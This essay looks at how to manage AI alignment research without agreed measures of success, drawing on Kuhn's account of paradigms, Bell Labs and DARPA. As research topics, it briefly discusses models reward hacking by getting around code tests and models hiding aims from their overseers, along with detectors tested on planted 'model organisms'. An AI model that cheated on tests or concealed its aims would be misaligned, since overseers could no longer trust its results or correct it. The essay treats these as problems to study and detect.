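# Managing alignment research when success criteria are unclear

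## What a manager must decide when a field has no agreed measure of success

AI alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably act as their developers intend, including when the systems are more capable than the people checking them. AI companies, universities and small non-profit organisations all do it. People in the field do not agree on how to measure progress, and many call the field preparadigmatic, meaning that its researchers have no shared concepts, methods or standards of success. Research managers, meaning anyone who directs or coaches researchers, still have to guide the work despite this disagreement.

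Suppose a manager has two alignment projects and money to continue only one. The first team is trying to stop a language model from reward hacking, which means earning good marks by cheating, for example by getting around the tests that check its code. On the team's fixed set of 100 coding tasks, the model did 70 without cheating in January and now does 88. The second team is two people with a new definition of what it means for a model to hide an aim from its overseers. If they are right, most current tests for deception measure the wrong thing. They have run no experiments, and they cannot yet say which experiment would prove them wrong.

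Whether the manager should keep the team with the score, as most people would probably be inclined to do at first, depends on how the manager handles three tasks: picking problems, judging progress and giving feedback. Picking problems means deciding whether to fund work on cheating on code or on hidden aims. Judging progress means deciding whether 18 more points, or a definition, has brought anyone closer to AI systems that behave as intended. Giving feedback means telling the researchers next week how to do better work. The team with the score gets much of its feedback from the test, while the other team has to get it from people, who may well disagree with one another.

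### Science before and after a paradigm

The word "preparadigmatic" goes back to Thomas Kuhn, a physicist who became a historian and philosopher of science. *The Route to Normal Science*, a chapter of his *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), uses the study of light as its first example. From antiquity until the end of the seventeenth century, no view of light was generally accepted. One school held that light was particles coming off bodies, another that it was a change in the medium between the body and the eye, and a third that it was an interaction between the medium and something the eye sent out. Each school stressed the phenomena it could explain best, and added ad hoc explanations for the rest or left them for later. A writer on optics could take nothing for granted, so he started again from the foundations, chose whatever experiments suited him, and addressed the other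 schools as much as he investigated light.

Kuhn counted these people as scientists, and Newton drew on their results. But Newton's *Opticks* gave the field its first paradigm. Kuhn used that word for an achievement impressive enough to draw researchers away from rival schools and open-ended enough to leave them plenty to do. He called the work that follows normal science, meaning research that extends and refines the accepted achievement. For example, eighteenth-century physicists followed Newton in believing that light was made of particles, so they looked for the pressure those particles should exert on solid bodies, which the early wave theorists had never done.

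The theory of light later went through two revolutions. Young and Fresnel's work in the early nineteenth century led physicists to replace particles with waves, and early in the twentieth Planck, Einstein and others replaced the waves with photons. In normal periods, scientists mostly ignore anomalies, the results their paradigm can't account for, or explain them away, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*. When enough troublesome anomalies accumulate, scientists lose confidence in the paradigm and some start looking for a replacement. Kuhn held that no rule fixes how much weight each unsolved puzzle deserves, so reasonable people can differ about when to switch.

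According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a paradigm gives researchers new puzzles, approaches to solving them, and a standard for judging proposed solutions. That is most of what a manager needs to pick problems, give feedback and judge progress. Without a paradigm, the manager usually has to rely on research taste, the ability to judge which problems and approaches will prove worthwhile before the results are in. That judgment is difficult because, as Kuhn put it, all the facts that could bear on the subject are likely to seem equally relevant in a field with no paradigm.

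### Three ways to evaluate research

Different parts of alignment research are at different stages of Kuhn's model. In the fifth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. He does this to learn how much alignment research AI systems could safely take over, but the sorting is just as useful to someone managing people.

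Some research aims to improve a number. People who build AI models, for example, have long measured how well a model predicts internet text. Such a number becomes a progress metric when researchers in a field agree to treat an improvement in it as a sign of progress. Some researchers want a progress metric for alignment auditing, the practice of examining a model for hidden flaws. The reward-hacking project also has a number to improve, at least as far as its own team is concerned.

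Carlsmith calls other research "normal science", borrowing Kuhn's term loosely. Its evaluators ask whether an experiment was well designed, how to interpret the result, what that interpretation predicts and what to try next. One example in alignment is interpretability research that traces the circuits a model uses to reach an answer. Researchers can test whether they have found the right circuit by predicting what will happen if they disable part of it and then disabling it, though no single number can show that they are right. Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of judging work like this, because they can run experiments and, in some fields, check proofs.

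Nobody can yet check the claims of conceptual research by experiment or formal proof, so people think, argue and arrive at a view, and no later result shows who was right. Carlsmith compares this work to philosophy, futurism and some political debate, and he thinks people have a fairly weak record of judging it. One of his alignment examples is the 2018 proposal by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues for AI safety via debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. Defining hidden aims is also conceptual research.

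A project that can't be tested now may become testable later. Models are now capable enough for researchers to test some ideas about debate and about deceptive models that they could once only discuss. So the manager can reasonably ask the second team what would have to happen before someone could test their definition, and roughly when. Asking colleagues to judge the project is less reliable. Carlsmith has met people who think conceptual work is basically the only alignment research that matters and people who think it is basically irrelevant, so two respected colleagues could give opposite verdicts on the second project even if they agreed about everything in it.

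### Goodhart's law

The first team's score may also become less accurate as the team tries to raise it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people optimise for the measure. Suppose the test was accurate in January, with the model avoiding cheating 70% of the time both on the test and in ordinary use. The team could spend a week making the model less inclined to cheat in general, which would add one point on the test and one point in ordinary use. Or it could spend the week training away the particular cheats that the test detects, which would add three points on the test and nothing in ordinary use.

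| Weeks on cheating in general | Weeks on the test's own cheats | Score on the test | Honest in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0 | 88 | 88% |
| 9 | 3 | 88 | 79% |
| 0 | 6 | 88 | 70% |

The manager sees 88 whichever route produced it. The route with no real improvement is the fastest, and it is the only one that works if the manager demands 88 within six weeks. *Reframing Organizations* (Bolman and Deal, 2017) describes the same thing in business, where employees under pressure come to see cheating as the only way to meet their targets. Wells Fargo, an American bank, fired more than 5,000 lower-level staff after such cheating, but offered the executive above them a $125 million exit bonus. Volkswagen cheated for years on the emissions tests of its "clean" diesel cars.

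A score can mislead even when nobody cheats. Suppose a team trains twenty versions of its model and keeps the one that scores highest. If real quality and luck on the test vary independently, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of three points, the winner will on average score about eight points above the typical version but be only about four points better, with luck accounting for the rest.

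In most fields a manager could catch this with a second test that the team has never seen. That partly works for the coding tasks too. But alignment research also aims to cover systems more capable than the people checking them, and nobody can fill in the last column of the table for those systems. Cheating on code is a proxy task, a measurable substitute for a goal that nobody can yet measure. The rise to 88 is still evidence, but how strong it is depends on how the team spent its weeks, which the manager can at least ask about.

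### The dispute over "preparadigmatic"

John Wentworth (2021), in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, treats the label as a guide to what the second team should do in the meantime. Wentworth, an independent researcher, thinks alignment lacks the right frames, meaning ways of posing the problem, and that finding them is a central part of the job. He quotes Kuhn on optics before Newton and tells newcomers that they too will spend a lot of effort explaining their frames, their tools, why they chose their problem and what results they expect. The field needs that discussion to arrive at a paradigm, and the researchers need it to get funding and useful comments. On this view, the two people with the definition have been doing their job, and the manager should ask them to write more.

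Thomas Kwa, another alignment researcher, replied that this misreads Kuhn. He argues that researchers with different frames converge when one of them gets a result that the others have to admit is impressive, not by talking until they reach some average of their frames. Kwa cites Kuhn's sentence that "Paradigms gain their status because they are more successful than their competitors" at solving a few problems that practitioners already see as acute. Kwa concludes that researchers should find out which problems people in the other camps think important, then solve one of those in their own way. He allows that a frame needs some development first.

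The two are closer than they sound, since Wentworth also wants every researcher to be able to name the field's most important problems and say how they will solve them. Kuhn's history of electricity offers some support to both. In the early eighteenth century, there were almost as many views of electricity as important experimenters. One group thought of it as a fluid, which helped them explain conduction but gave them trouble with attraction and repulsion. This idea led several of them to try to bottle it, and in the 1740s the result was the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. Benjamin Franklin then explained how the jar worked, which Kuhn calls the most effective argument for Franklin's theory. The field later adopted the theory even though it could not explain why two negatively charged bodies repel each other.

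So a result won the others over, as Kwa says it must. But the jar came from people working within a framework their rivals did not share. A manager in 1740 who ranked the schools by how many known effects each could explain would have had no particular reason to back the fluid theorists.

In the discussion under Adam Shimi's *My Number 1 Epistemology Book Recommendation* (2024), Kwa also argued that alignment researchers overrate Kuhn compared with case studies of complex engineering, such as the Apollo programme. Physicists without a shared framework can disagree even about what it means to explain something. But alignment researchers, Kwa says, want a particular thing, a superintelligent AI that is good for humanity, and are mostly confused about how to build it. He expects theories of AI agents to look more like biology than physics, with much of the work remaining after the broad picture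 is clear. He adds that Kuhn's stages have no clear empirical support beyond the cases in Kuhn's own book.

That last point seems right, and it should make anyone cautious about drawing a management method from Kuhn. The Apollo comparison helps a manager pick problems, because engineers can work backwards from what they want to build, but it helps much less with judging progress. Apollo's engineers could fire a rocket engine on a test stand to see whether it worked, while alignment researchers have no equivalent test for a system more capable than they are.

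### What history can and cannot tell a manager

Apollo and the Leyden jar are both arguments from history, which has the large advantage that the outcomes are known. Someone studying an old laboratory can compare what its managers believed at the time with what turned out to be true, which alignment managers cannot yet do with their own decisions.

Past cases can also show how a field gets its first measure. Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature*, which Shimi recommends, is about people who wanted to measure heat before anyone had a thermometer they could trust. To compare their instruments, they looked for fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature. Without a reliable thermometer they could not check that the points were fixed, and water turned out to boil at a less steady temperature than they had hoped. They started with poor instruments anyway and used those to make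 better ones. A first progress metric for alignment would probably be about as crude as those early instruments.

*Shared Frames Are Capital Investments in Coordination* recounts that when Claude Shannon invented information theory at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company, it came with no ready method for getting more calls through the same wires. Practical compression came later. The theory immediately gave engineers a new way to frame their problems, with the content of a message separate from the means of sending it. This is the ideal precedent for the team with the definition, which is a reason to be suspicious of it. People tell the story because the theory worked, and they rarely write about new concepts that led nowhere.

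Looking only at famous discoveries can mislead a manager about how much freedom to give researchers. Suppose 160 laboratories leave their researchers free and 8 of them make a famous discovery, while 40 laboratories work to milestones and 4 of them do. The laboratories with milestones succeed twice as often, 10% of the time against 5%. But two thirds of the famous discoveries come from the free laboratories, so someone who reads only about discoveries will conclude that freedom works better.

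One reader of Shimi's post remarked that scientific ideas tend to look almost obvious once somebody has had them, so it becomes hard to see why they took years. In hindsight, a manager who turned one down looks foolish for what may have been a sensible decision.

Kuhn's own examples may be unrepresentative. A commenter in *Highlights From The Comments On Kuhn* (2019) objects that he relies repeatedly on a few atypical cases, and that molecular biology and fundamental physics work too differently for one theory of science to cover both. This is one person's opinion, although the commenter says many historians and philosophers share the complaint about the examples. It is a good reason to study biologists and engineers as well as physicists, and to look at the projects that managers at places like Bell Labs cancelled as well as those they are famous for. It is also a reason to base any estimate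 of how often a way of managing works on studies that counted the failures.

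## Bell Labs: free researchers, practical problems and annual ranking

Bell Telephone Laboratories did research and development for the Bell System, the regulated monopoly that provided most American telephone service until 1984. People who want to give researchers more freedom often cite it, because its staff invented the transistor, founded information theory and helped work out the theory of the laser. Its most influential manager was Mervin Kelly, a physicist who became director of research in 1936 and served as president from 1951 to 1959. Kelly gave some researchers unusual freedom, but he also surrounded them with people who knew what the telephone network needed. By the 1960s, their managers were ranking them against one another every year.

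### Kelly's three areas

Kelly sorted technical work by how far anyone could plan it. *Mervin Joe Kelly* (Pierce, 1975) describes the scheme largely in Kelly's own words. John Pierce was an engineer who joined the Labs in 1936 and later ran a large part of its research. He kept out of Kelly's way because he found him alarming.

Research and fundamental development formed the unscheduled area. Researchers looked for new knowledge, materials and methods. Fundamental developers learned enough about a discovery for other engineers to design with it. Kelly set no timetable for either, because nobody could predict when a device built on really new ideas would work.

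About 10% of the scientific and technical staff worked in systems engineering. Systems engineers decided which new systems the Labs should develop, what each should do, what it should cost, and roughly how to build it. Kelly drew them from research, development and telephone operations, and he wanted people objective enough to appraise work in all three.

Most of the staff worked in specific development, which followed a plan. Engineers built a laboratory model and then a preproduction model to test in the field, before preparing a final design for the factory.

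Kelly's favourite example was the Nike antiaircraft missile. A systems study found that engineers already knew enough to build it, except in one area of radar. Researchers closed that gap before the Labs took on the project. Kelly had seen other military projects mix research with development, probably to save time, but he thought it had slowed them down.

The separation let managers hold development engineers to deadlines without setting any for researchers. Kelly also tried to stop researchers from following their own inventions into development. According to Invention & Technology's *What Made Bell Labs Great*, he told the Royal Society in 1950 that scientists who did so would lose touch with the forefront of their field, and that many would eventually stop producing good research.

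Pierce admired the scheme but thought it depended on strong leaders. He warned that under weak leaders, researchers could drift from the organisation's purpose, everyone else could ignore them, and systems engineers could lose touch with both research and operations.

### How problems reached the researchers

The telephone network constantly produced problems, and researchers could usually tell from the network whether they had solved them. For example, long-distance lines needed vacuum tubes to amplify the signal, and the tubes burned out. Before he became a senior manager, Kelly led a group that raised the tubes' life from 1,000 hours to 80,000.

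Most people at the Labs worked on problems their managers gave them. In *The Boring Part of Bell Labs*, Elizabeth (2025) interviews her father, who worked at the applied site in Holmdel, New Jersey, in the 1970s. His manager gave him jobs such as working out how many spare circuit boards technicians should stock, and finding a way for salesmen to quote a price on the spot. He solved the second with a cardboard slide rule and a statistical method he had come across in graduate school. He could choose the method, but he never learned how the jobs had reached his manager.

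Researchers had more say in choosing problems. James Fisk, who succeeded Kelly as president, thought that of a thousand scientific problems a hundred or so would be interesting, but "only one or two will be truly rewarding" to both science and the company. *How did places like Bell Labs know how to ask the right questions?* (Gilliam, 2023) quotes him as saying that the Labs tried to provide an atmosphere in which picking those one or two was each researcher's own responsibility and "essentially automatic".

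When John Pierce arrived at Bell Labs, his superiors told him to do research on vacuum tubes, about which he knew almost nothing, and then mostly left him alone. In the oral history *John R. Pierce*, recorded in 1979, he calls this "close to cruel and unusual punishment". "Too much freedom is horrible," he says, and he guesses that for every person who needs more freedom, ten need more help in finding their way. Some nearby colleagues were secretive, but William Shockley, another newcomer, taught him a good deal. Pierce learned by talking to people that engineers needed better tubes for their amplifiers. He describes this process as osmosis.

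Gilliam presents this as the system working as it should. That seems generous, since Pierce also says "Heaven knows how I found anything useful to do". A less able or less sociable researcher might have spent years on tubes that nobody wanted.

The Labs did several things to make osmosis more likely. In *Memories*, Noll (2015), who was a researcher at the Labs' headquarters in Murray Hill, New Jersey, in the 1960s, recalls that managers hired scientists whose dissertations matched the Labs' interests, so a good deal of the steering happened before anyone started work. Some staff spent a few months at a local telephone company to see how it did the job. A researcher with an idea only had to convince a department head and didn't need to write a long proposal.

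Colleagues in development and manufacturing also came to researchers with questions. Gilliam says the Labs had one hard rule, that nobody could refuse a request for help. But Noll quotes Ralph Bown, who ran research from 1951 to 1955, defending a research group's freedom to refuse to work on problems that others proposed. The two accounts are compatible if Gilliam meant requests for advice and Bown meant whole projects. If both meant the same kind of request, at least one account describes an ideal rather than the practice.

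Systems engineers matched researchers with useful problems that conversation alone had missed. A researcher who chats with factory staff will probably hear of a useful problem, but has no way of knowing whether it is the best one available. Gilliam imagines a systems engineer who notices that the company is spending a fortune on maintaining wire in certain climates. The engineer can work out what a solution may cost and what conditions it has to survive, then take the problem to the metallurgists. Solving such dull problems could save enormous sums. Chemists at the Labs developed a plastic to replace the lead sheathing on telephone cables, and one executive liked to point out that it saved more than the Labs' whole research budget for the decade.

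On the mobile phone, systems engineers worked in the other direction, from an idea towards a product. In 1966 the Labs heard that the government might release more of the radio spectrum. Two systems engineers, Dick Frenkiel and Phil Porter, went back to a short memo from 1947, in which colleagues had proposed dividing the country into hexagonal cells so that a few frequencies could serve many callers. The memo had left open how large a cell should be, how to split a cell when it filled up with users, and how to pass a call from one cell to the next as the caller drove along. Frenkiel and Porter spent most of the year on these questions, and a third systems engineer, Joel Engel, joined them about a year later. Development engineers still had hundreds of problems to solve, but the three had given them good reason to think that none was impossible.

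### The transistor

Kelly was interested in semiconductors partly because telephone exchanges made their connections with electromechanical relays, which were expensive to maintain. He hoped for a switch with no moving parts. Semiconductors conduct electricity less well than metals but better than insulators such as glass. The Labs already used them in some devices, but it made those devices by recipe. For certain parts it used copper from one particular mine because that copper worked best, and Kelly admitted that nobody knew why.

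As director of research, Kelly hired Shockley and other young physicists who understood quantum mechanics, which promised to explain how materials such as copper oxide behave. Pierce quotes Shockley as saying that Kelly's push for new telephone devices, together with new theories about copper oxide, led him to invent a structure "that would have worked as a transistor".

In 1938 Kelly let a small group that included Shockley choose its own problems within the semiconductor field. According to Invention & Technology, Kelly told his superiors in a report two years later that such work would bring no immediate results for the business but might prove very important. Shockley's early attempts at a semiconductor amplifier failed.

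The war then supplied much of what he had lacked. Radar needed better semiconductor parts, so Russell Ohl, a chemist at the Labs, tested more than a hundred crystalline materials and settled on silicon. Metallurgists down the corridor helped him purify it. In July 1945 Kelly made solid-state physics the main subject of the physical-research department. He also set up small groups that mixed disciplines. Shockley's group had theorists, experimental physicists, a chemist and a circuit expert.

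Shockley still wanted to make an amplifier, so he tried to use an electric field to change how well a sliver of semiconductor conducted, but it failed again. According to Riordan (2010), in *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money*, Shockley asked John Bardeen, a theorist who had just joined, to find out why. Bardeen suggested that electrons trapped at the surface were keeping the field out. The Labs encouraged him and the experimentalist Walter Brattain to study the surface, rather than pressing them for another amplifier. They studied it for more than a year, until an accidental discovery in November 1947 showed them how to make the first transistor.

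In the summer of 1947, the group had an explanation of why its device had failed and experiments that could test the explanation. Carlsmith calls this kind of progress normal science, and managers who were physicists themselves could recognise it. A count of working amplifiers would have missed it, because the group still had none after nearly a decade of interest in the idea.

As his scheme required, Kelly then formed a fundamental development group to learn how to make transistors for the telephone system. He put another manager in charge of it and left Shockley free to do research. Shockley later devised the junction transistor, which was sturdier and became the standard. The development work was less glamorous, and one manager remembered the transistor of 1949 as just another job that meant a lot of overtime.

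The work was not divided as neatly as Kelly's organisation chart. The Roots of Progress' *Shuttling between science and invention* uses the case to argue that research does not always split into basic and applied, or proceed directly from one to the other. Bardeen's study of surfaces, for example, was basic physics, but he began it because a device did not work.

### The annual merit review

Each year, Noll gave his department head a list of his accomplishments, including technical memoranda, published papers, talks and patents. Some time later, his boss told him about his raise. Noll learned only afterwards how much had happened between those two steps.

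All the department heads in a division met and tried to rank their professional staff by merit in a single list. They argued, sometimes at length, about why one person should rank above another, and wrote comments to justify the result. They sent this rough list to their director, who settled the final order and divided it into eight bands. A separate salary review then compared the merit ranking with the pay ranking, and anyone who ranked high but earned relatively little got a large raise.

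Suppose a division had 80 professional staff, with ten in each band. A physicist who ranked 6th on merit but 45th on salary would be in the top band for merit and the fifth for pay. The raise would close part of that gap in the first year, and later raises would close more of it if the physicist kept the high rank. Department heads also had a "Green Book" of charts that plotted salary against age, and later against experience, to compare a person's pay with that of others at the same stage.

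Noll acknowledges that department heads favoured their own people, and that some disliked one another and took it out on one another's staff. Some researchers also had harder assignments than others. The director, who usually knew the work across the division, had to correct for these biases, and presumably some directors did this better than others.

The method was useful to a manager without an agreed measure of good research because nobody had to decide how many points a theory of speech was worth. Instead, someone had to argue, in front of colleagues who knew the work, that the speech researcher had done better than the chemist. But a ranking always puts someone first, even in a year when nobody in the division has done anything useful, so it doesn't show whether the division is making progress. A list of papers and patents also favours people who produce many small results, which is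 a fairly mild case of Goodhart's law as long as the department heads have read the papers.

The review gave researchers almost no useful feedback. They could infer from a raise that somebody approved of them, but not what to do differently. Elizabeth's father remembers much the same at Holmdel, where feedback came mostly through yearly appraisals and occasionally through informal comments, usually when a client was unhappy.

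Researchers learned more from bosses who could follow their work. Research department heads had to keep doing their own research. Pierce, by then an executive director, once bypassed two levels of management and burst into Noll's office to see some results for himself, which petrified Noll. Kelly would remember the details of an experiment a year after someone explained it to him. He could also be savage. After Kelly criticised his staff at a meeting, the radio engineer Harald Friis lost several nights' sleep.

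Managers moved people who produced no results, and they closed whole areas after years without significant progress. Noll mentions a study of intelligence in pigeons and a much bigger project to send calls through hollow pipes called waveguides, which the Labs dropped in favour of optical fibre. Pierce says that changing direction was easy because all the money came from one place and followed whatever people were doing. Researchers on vacuum tubes moved to transistors and lasers without being ordered to, because they found them more interesting. A researcher whose grant pays for one named project can't switch so easily.

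Pierce also noticed an unwritten rule that the less inspired a piece of research was, the more useful it had to be for the Labs to encourage it, while very good researchers faced few questions about usefulness. One head of research said in Invention & Technology that he recognised the very good ones by asking whether they owned the field and had written the book on it. Both standards relied on evidence from outside the Labs, either from the telephone network or from scientists elsewhere.

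Even with that help, able managers made large mistakes. Kelly doubted that communication satellites were a good idea, and Pierce found it easier to get support for one after Kelly retired. Pierce also had strong dislikes, and later attacked speech recognition research. The Labs also spent more than $500 million developing the Picturephone, a telephone with a screen. Noll says the only consumer research was a demonstration at the 1964 New York World's Fair, and consumers did not want the service when it went on sale.

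### The Schön fraud

Jan Hendrik Schön would have done very well under almost any of these standards. He was a young physicist at Bell Labs around 2000, when it belonged to Lucent, an equipment maker spun off from AT&T. He reported a series of spectacular results, including transistors made from a single layer of organic molecules. In 2001 he was publishing a paper about every eight days, many of them in *Science* and *Nature*. Other laboratories tried and failed to repeat his results.

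In 2002 physicists elsewhere noticed that graphs from supposedly different experiments contained the same random noise. Bell Labs asked a committee under Malcolm Beasley of Stanford University to investigate. The committee examined 24 allegations and found misconduct in 16, and Bell Labs fired Schön. He had reused data from one experiment in another and had presented curves calculated from equations as measurements. He had kept no proper laboratory notebooks, had deleted most of his original data, and could not produce a working device.

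The committee cleared all of his co-authors of misconduct. But it found that none of them had witnessed the most important measurements, and it asked whether they had taken enough professional responsibility for the papers. It directed this question above all at Bertram Batlogg, the senior scientist in the collaboration, who might have demanded extra checks on such extraordinary results. The committee did not claim that Batlogg had broken a rule, because scientists had no agreed standard for what a co-author must verify. It did not judge the Labs' managers, because its task was to establish whether there had been misconduct.

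Some Bell Labs habits from the 1960s might have caught Schön earlier. Noll says the Labs gave every scientist a bound, numbered notebook and required a colleague to read and sign any entry that might lead to a patent. People like Pierce also visited researchers and wanted to see the result rather than the paper. Asking to watch a device working would have taken a manager an afternoon. Alignment researchers can often do the equivalent by rerunning a colleague's code on the same model, and a manager should probably insist on this most firmly when the result is exciting.

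### The legend and the money

Popular accounts of Bell Labs focus on a small minority of its staff. Noll puts the formal research area at about 6% of employees, which would be roughly 840 of the 14,000 people there in 1965, and research spending at about 12% of the budget. In the foreword to his book, another former employee says that research made up 10% of the Labs, and Gilliam gives a range of 7% to 18% of staff, depending on the year and the source. Different definitions of research probably explain part of the disagreement, since some development departments did research too. By any of these figures, most people at the Labs worked on assigned projects.

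People at Bell Labs stopped to talk in the long corridors and kept their office doors open. Noll calls it a myth that the Labs built the corridors to make scientists bump into one another, though architects and managers often repeat the story.

Claude Shannon, who juggled and rode a unicycle in the corridors, was not typical either. Before he became famous for information theory, he worked on aiming guns and on codes for the war effort, and engineers regularly asked him for advice. According to Gilliam, the Labs then rewarded him with something like the status of a retired professor, and he accomplished little compared with his earlier work. When Shannon decided to leave for MIT in 1956, he wrote to his supervisor that his freedom had always seemed "something of a special favor". A manager who gives researchers the freedom of Shannon's later years is copying his reward without the practical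 work and contact with engineers that preceded it.

Other researchers faced real limits, even when these were hard to see. In 1932 Karl Jansky, while looking for the sources of static on transatlantic calls, found that some of it came from interstellar space. His discovery founded radio astronomy, but his managers barred him from pursuing it because it had nothing to do with telephones. William Baker, who ran research from 1955 to 1973, became annoyed when people said his researchers had been free to do anything. He told Noll that managers chose and directed the research areas in a way that left researchers believing they had a lot of freedom.

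The Labs sometimes relaxed these limits. In the 1960s Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson, who worked on communication problems, spent part of their time there measuring noise from the sky. Using an antenna that colleagues had built for Pierce's first satellite experiment, they found the faint radiation left over from the early universe, a discovery that won them a Nobel Prize.

Noll estimates that research cost the Bell System about 0.3% of its revenues in the mid-1960s. Riordan argues that because the telephone monopoly provided steady income, managers like Kelly could support projects that might not pay off for decades. The company could also be fairly sure it would still be running the network when the results arrived.

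The breakup of the Bell System in 1984 removed that assurance. *Inside Bell Labs* (Begley, 1988) opens with a stockholder demanding to know why the company was paying a scientist to study ants in Brazil. In 1990 Penzias, by then in charge of research, reorganised it around the business's near-term needs. Robert Dynes, a physicist who left, told *Invention & Technology* that doing really good research and leading one's field had once been enough, but that relevance to the company's business had become the important yardstick. Keeping the same managers and buildings was not enough to preserve the old way of working once the income became uncertain.

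### A telephone system for alignment

Pierce thought Bell Labs succeeded because other people depended on its researchers and were eager for what they produced. In alignment, the closest equivalent is the people who already use AI models. Programmers run into a model's cheating much as telephone technicians ran into worn-out relays. These users can tell the reward-hacking team which cheats cause the most trouble and whether a fix works outside the team's own 100 tasks.

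An alignment group could also appoint a systems engineer, who would collect reports of failures, keep up with what the researchers had learned, and bring them problems with the constraints already worked out. Gilliam suggests at least one for every ten or so basic researchers. A small group might find that expensive, but it would cost less than having ten researchers each spend a year finding a problem through gradual exposure.

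The two people with a new definition of hidden aims need a different customer. The most promising is whoever decides whether an AI company should release a new model, since that person has to judge whether the model is deceiving its overseers. The manager could ask that person what evidence would change the decision, and pass the answer to the pair. This would give them a need to work on without a deadline, much like Kelly's wish for a switch with no moving parts.

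Neither arrangement would work as well as the telephone network did. Callers complained when a line failed, but nobody would complain about a model that successfully hid its aims. The network also did much the same job in 1970 as in 1950, while many alignment researchers worry about systems that nobody has built yet. If they worked only on faults in current products, they could dismiss an early sign of a much larger problem, as the Labs did with Jansky's static.

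Kelly's physicists also had the advantage of working in a mature science. In 1938 the best theory of semiconductors predicted that current would flow most easily in one direction across the junction with a metal, and experiments showed that it flowed more easily in the other. The theorists could therefore find out that they were wrong and try again. A manager can safely leave people alone for longer when they have an experiment like that. The pair with the definition do not have one yet, so their manager would do better to drop in on them often, as Pierce did with his colleagues at the Labs.

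## DARPA: programme managers with deadlines and milestones

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), part of the US Department of Defense, sets time limits for both its research and the people who manage it, whereas Mervin Kelly refused to set a timetable for research at Bell Labs. President Eisenhower founded DARPA in 1958 in response to Sputnik, and it has since backed early work on the internet, stealth aircraft and miniature GPS receivers. Its programme managers are technical experts who design a research programme, pay outside teams to do all the research, and can stop paying them. According to DARPA (2016), most programme managers stay for four or five years, and the agency prints their leaving date on their ID badges.

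A programme manager's short term is meant to make them hurry, and it also makes projects easier to stop. A new manager has no loyalty to a predecessor's ideas or contractors and can cut whatever isn't working.

### From an idea to a contract

Applicants for programme manager jobs pitch a programme at interview. Joshua Elliott, a physicist who managed programmes from 2017 to 2023, says in Statecraft's *How to Run Good DARPA Programs* that nine times out of ten the new manager changes or drops the idea. Managers visit laboratories, hold workshops and ask researchers what they are working on. DARPA promises to keep the written answers private, so researchers describe work they would not otherwise share.

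A manager with a promising idea often pays for a seedling, a small, quick study of whether it could work. Ranka, a DARPA manager from 2008 to 2013, writes in the essay *DARPA* that a seedling is meant to move an idea "from disbelief to doubt". For example, the Stanford mathematician Gunnar Carlsson thought that topology, the study of shapes that survive stretching, could help analyse very large data sets. His seedling revealed patterns in one data set that existing methods had missed, and DARPA then approved a multi-year programme.

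To get that approval, the manager has to persuade an office director, then a council from across the agency, and finally DARPA's director. The director and deputy make the decision themselves, because the agency thinks committee votes tend to favour proposals that nobody objects to. The manager then publishes a call for bids. Ranka says work starts about six months after approval, though the steps in the essay add up to nearly eight months: a month to write the call, six to nine weeks for bids, two months to judge them and three to sign contracts.

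Once the work begins, researchers get far more feedback than Bell Labs researchers got from their annual review. Elliott brought all his teams together every six months, sometimes 200 people. He held working-group calls five times a week and spent whole days at each team's site going through the details.

Programme managers set milestones before the work starts, and DARPA uses them to decide whether to keep funding it. The ALASA programme was supposed to launch small satellites cheaply from an aircraft, using a new fuel that needed no separate oxidiser. Tests showed that the fuel was dangerously volatile, and commercial rockets were getting cheaper, so DARPA stopped developing the launch vehicle at the end of 2015.

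Not every DARPA programme manager has worked to specific milestones. Cheney and Van Atta, in *DARPA's Process for Creating New Programs*, studied how nine programmes began and found no single process. Marko Slusarczuk, who took over a programme on high-definition displays in 1989, had no specific milestones and never needed approval for a decision. He required any university team that received more than $250,000 from him to send its lead researcher to a display company to learn what problems the company had.

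### Heilmeier's questions

George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977, wrote a list of questions for anyone proposing a programme, and managers still have to answer them. Suppose the two people with a new definition of hidden aims ask DARPA to fund a detector based on it.

| Heilmeier's question | The pair's answer | Is it good enough? |
|---|---|---|
| What are you trying to do, in plain words? | Tell whether an AI model has an aim that it hides from its overseers | Yes |
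| How do people do it today, and what are the limits? | They question the model, set traps for it and examine its internal workings, but a model that hides its aim well could pass | Yes |
| What is new, and why should it work? | The definition points to different evidence of hiding | Partly, since nobody has tested it |
| Who cares? | Whoever decides whether to release a model | Yes |
| What are the risks? | The definition may be wrong, or developers may come to trust a detector that misses things | Partly |
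| How much will it cost? | Two salaries and some computing for the first year | For that year only |
| How long will it take? | A year to reach a first test | For the first test only |
| What are the mid-term and final "exams"? | Find aims that another team has planted, then find real ones | For the mid-term only |

For the mid-term exam, another team could train twenty models and deliberately give ten of them a hidden aim, without revealing which. Alignment researchers call deliberately flawed models "model organisms". The pair would then use their detector to pick out the ten. If they get nine right, the detector can clearly find planted aims, because guessing would do that well only about once in 1,800 attempts.

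For the final exam, they would have to examine a model that nobody has tampered with. If the detector finds a hidden aim, other researchers can look for further signs of it. If it finds nothing, the model may be honest or the detector may be unable to detect aims that develop during training, and nobody can check which is true. A planted aim may be much easier to find than one that emerged by itself. Passing the mid-term would be encouraging, but the manager still wouldn't know how often the detector misses aims that nobody planted.

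Ranka thinks a programme is not ready to start if any of the questions has no answer. By that rule, neither the pair nor a good deal of alignment research should get a full programme. But the pair could reasonably get a seedling to build the mid-term exam. Somebody else should plant the aims, so that the pair don't set their own exam. In a programme on AI that could coach small teams of people, Elliott similarly hired a separate group to build the test environment and run the evaluations.

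### Stealth aircraft

The final test of success was much easier to define for Have Blue, the programme that produced the first stealth aircraft. By the early 1970s, Soviet air defences had become so good that American planners doubted their aircraft could get through. In 1974 Chuck Myers, a Pentagon official, suggested building a combat aircraft that was very hard to detect to Robert Moore, the deputy head of a DARPA office. Moore had the programme manager, Ken Perko, ask aircraft companies for designs.

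Most companies proposed designs that reflected slightly less radar. DARPA wanted a reduction of at least a factor of ten, so it could reject those designs even though nobody had built such an aircraft before. DARPA had left Lockheed out because it was not making tactical aircraft, but Lockheed heard about the project and asked to take part without pay. By the summer of 1975, only Lockheed and Northrop had credible designs.

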